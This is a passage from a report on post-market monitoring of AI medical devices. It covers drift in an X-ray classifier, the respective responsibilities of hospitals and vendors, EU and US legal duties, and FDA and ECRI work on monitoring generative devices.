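Specificity has fallen to 75%, far more than chance would explain. The result for sensitivity is inconclusive, because with only 20 ill patients its standard error is about 9 percentage points. The hospital would need about 100 ill patients to reduce that to 4 points. It should also consider what clinicians do with a false positive, because an extra look by a radiologist takes time, whereas an unnecessary course of antibiotics can harm the patient.

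Reversing the software change is the easiest fix if the resulting images are still good enough for the radiologists. If the hospital wants to keep the new processing, it can test another decision threshold. Brady and colleagues describe a breast-screening product whose update substantially changed the share of women recalled for further tests, so its users had to recalibrate the threshold. A new threshold helps if the classifier still ranks ill patients above healthy ones. If the ranking has worsened, the model needs retraining or different input images.

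If the labelled sample had shown no loss of accuracy, the right response would have been to add the new images to the reference set. A hospital that adds them without testing accuracy first will stop the alarm but leave any errors uncorrected.

Someone also needs the authority to act. *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (Health Data Management, 2026) reports that Marcus Schabacker, head of the non-profit safety organisation ECRI, told a conference in November 2026 that health systems should decide who has this authority before they introduce a tool. The article distinguishes three decisions: overriding one result, suspending the device across a unit, and bringing it back into use. For the X-ray classifier, the radiologist on duty could override a result, the head of department could suspend the device, and a group that has seen the new test results could bring it back into use.

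### What the hospital and the vendor can each do

With a commercial product, the vendor usually holds the model's parameters and training data, while the hospital holds the new cases and their outcomes, so neither can carry out every response alone.

| Response | When it fits | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the input | Wrong body part, bad header, failed exposure | Hospital |
| Withhold the output | Harm is likely and the affected cases are identifiable | Hospital, if its software can separate these cases |
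| Change the threshold | Scores have shifted but still rank patients well | Hospital, if the product allows it; otherwise the vendor |
| Recalibrate | Probabilities are too high or too low | Vendor, using the hospital's labelled cases |
| Retrain | The model ranks patients badly, or treatment has changed their risk | Vendor, with new cases from hospitals |
| Withdraw | No safe way to continue | Hospital locally; vendor or regulator everywhere |

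A hospital can technically recalibrate a product by adjusting the model's output probabilities, but it may then become responsible for a modified medical device. In 2024, Brady and colleagues wrote that all approved radiology products were locked and did not allow local tuning.

Vendors are also restricted in what they can change. In the US, a manufacturer can describe certain future changes in a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make these changes without a new application (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). A plan could cover retraining on images from new scanners, but not a change that nobody foresaw.

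Hospitals can supply cases that a vendor lacks. In Eindhoven, van Acht and colleagues saved the scans and plans of five patients with unusual anatomy to discuss possible retraining with the manufacturer. One patient had fluid in the lungs and another had air-filled intestines close to the lungs. The final outlines for such patients would need another review before training, because clinicians had deliberately left harmless errors uncorrected.

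The parties disagree about who should do routine monitoring. Van Acht and colleagues note that designing and maintaining a system takes hospitals a lot of time, and that one could argue suppliers should provide it. Brady and colleagues expect that building continuous monitoring internally would cost most institutions too much, but note that manufacturers may be unable to get the necessary data without local help. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the American Hospital Association told the FDA that monitoring should not be overly burdensome and pointed to disparities between hospitals.

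The vendor could supply the logging tools, reference statistics and notice of every update, while the hospital supplies local cases and investigates alarms. A purchase contract can specify these duties and the hospital's right to return to an earlier version. Smaller hospitals could share the work through a registry that pools results from many sites. Pooled results help find faults in the product, but each hospital still needs its own results to find a fault in one of its scanners.

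### Duties that are already law

General medical device law already applies to AI products. The EU Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to run a post-market surveillance system and report serious incidents. US rules (21 CFR Part 803) require manufacturers and hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device, and manufacturers must also report certain malfunctions.

Incident reports are a poor way to find gradual drift. If a classifier's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%, it misses ten more of every 100 patients with pneumonia, but each case looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis. Someone has to compare many cases to see the decline. Brady and colleagues knew of no specific requirement for manufacturers to monitor AI performance over time when they published their statement in January 2024.

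The EU AI Act goes further. Van Acht and colleagues explain that Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk AI to monitor its operation and keep its automatically generated logs. A hospital therefore cannot leave all monitoring to the vendor. Article 26 does not prescribe a method such as OOD detection or a control chart.

These duties are law but do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

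### Advice, research and requests for comment

In a 2024 statement of professional advice, Brady and colleagues suggest re-evaluating a model on fresh local cases at least once a year when real-time performance data are limited, or when a decline would not immediately affect patient safety. They acknowledge that a model could fail soon after one test and remain in use until the next. They add that a change in the input data or a new version from the vendor may call for an earlier test.

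The FDA has a research programme on the same problem. *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* lists projects on detecting out-of-distribution inputs, monitoring data drift and performance, and evaluating models across sites with federated methods. The programme develops tools and does not impose requirements on hospitals or manufacturers.

On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure AI devices in real use (Newberger, *Request for Comments*, 2025). In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the agency observes that many devices are evaluated mainly with retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in a changing environment. It asks which data sources and metrics organisations use, what triggers a closer assessment, and how they define and respond to a decline. It is particularly interested in methods already running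 at scale in clinical care. The agency states that the document is for discussion only and does not propose a policy.

ECRI (2026) is now collecting some of the missing evidence. In August 2026, it opened its problem-reporting network to AI errors and near misses, and published a survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Of these, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. The sample is too small and specialised to estimate how often AI fails, but the share unsure suggests that many organisations lack a way to tell when it does.

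On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to build a public surveillance system for AI devices. The agency has authorised more than 1,600 of these devices. ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from US hospitals, publish the results in a web-based tool and test selected devices in its laboratory. It is recruiting hospitals until March 2027. The contract doesn't require hospitals outside the project to monitor their devices.

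### Generative devices and the missing reference set

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. Generative devices produce new text, images or other content, for example by answering a patient's questions. Like the 2025 request, the paper is not guidance and does not change policy. It also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers for the approaches it discusses.

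Conventional evaluation uses a representative sample of inputs and outputs. The FDA recognises in the discussion paper that generative devices may have too wide a range of inputs and outputs for this approach (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). A patient description with only 20 yes-or-no details has over a million possible combinations, before any differences in wording.

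This also makes it hard to define a reference set. For the X-ray classifier, the reference set is adult frontal chest X-rays like those used in development. But many generative devices are built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company has trained on data the device maker may never see. Even if the device maker had those data, a question could resemble them and still fall outside the device's intended use. For example, the foundation model may have learned from millions of texts about cars, but a device that advises patients after surgery is not intended to answer questions about cars.

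The device maker could instead collect questions that fit the intended use and measure how far each new question lies from them in feature space. However, a suitable question may lie far from the collection because the patient has an unusual writing style. Missing a risky question because it resembles the collected ones is more dangerous. "Can I take ibuprofen?" is common after surgery, but the right answer changes if the patient mentioned a blood thinner five messages earlier. A monitor that checks single messages would miss this, while one that checks whole conversations would find few close matches for any conversation.

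The device also influences its own inputs. If an update makes it ask more follow-up questions, patients will write different messages even though the patients have not changed. A change in the model could then trigger an alarm about the inputs.

Arnold & Porter describe three forms of monitoring that the FDA is considering for these devices. The first is periodic re-benchmarking, or repeating a fixed set of tests. The device would have to meet thresholds set in advance (Mondaq, 2026). Because the questions stay the same, a lower score suggests that the device has changed. But the test does not detect new kinds of questions from patients. The same question can also produce different answers, so the tester should ask each one several times.

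The second is for clinicians to review a sample of real cases. This covers what patients ask, but rare tasks need their own samples. If a task makes up 1% of conversations, a random sample of 200 will contain two examples on average, and about 13% of such samples will contain none. The third is to monitor for drift or a decline in performance. The device maker first has to choose something to measure, such as the share of answers that clinicians correct.

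The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. This could bring useful devices to patients sooner, but it would also expose them to errors that testing had not ruled out. The monitor would therefore need to detect a decline in performance quickly enough to limit the harm. The agency asks how to divide the work of monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional bodies.

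Updates to the foundation model are another cause of drift, and neither the hospital nor the device manufacturer controls them. If the manufacturer runs its benchmark every three months and the model changes the day after a test, patients could use the altered device for almost three months before the next test. The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA expects manufacturers to evaluate the finished device, not just the foundation model, and that the agency asks how they could detect such updates through contracts or technical controls. A contract could require notice before each update, and a technical control could keep the device on a fixed version until the manufacturer has tested the new one.
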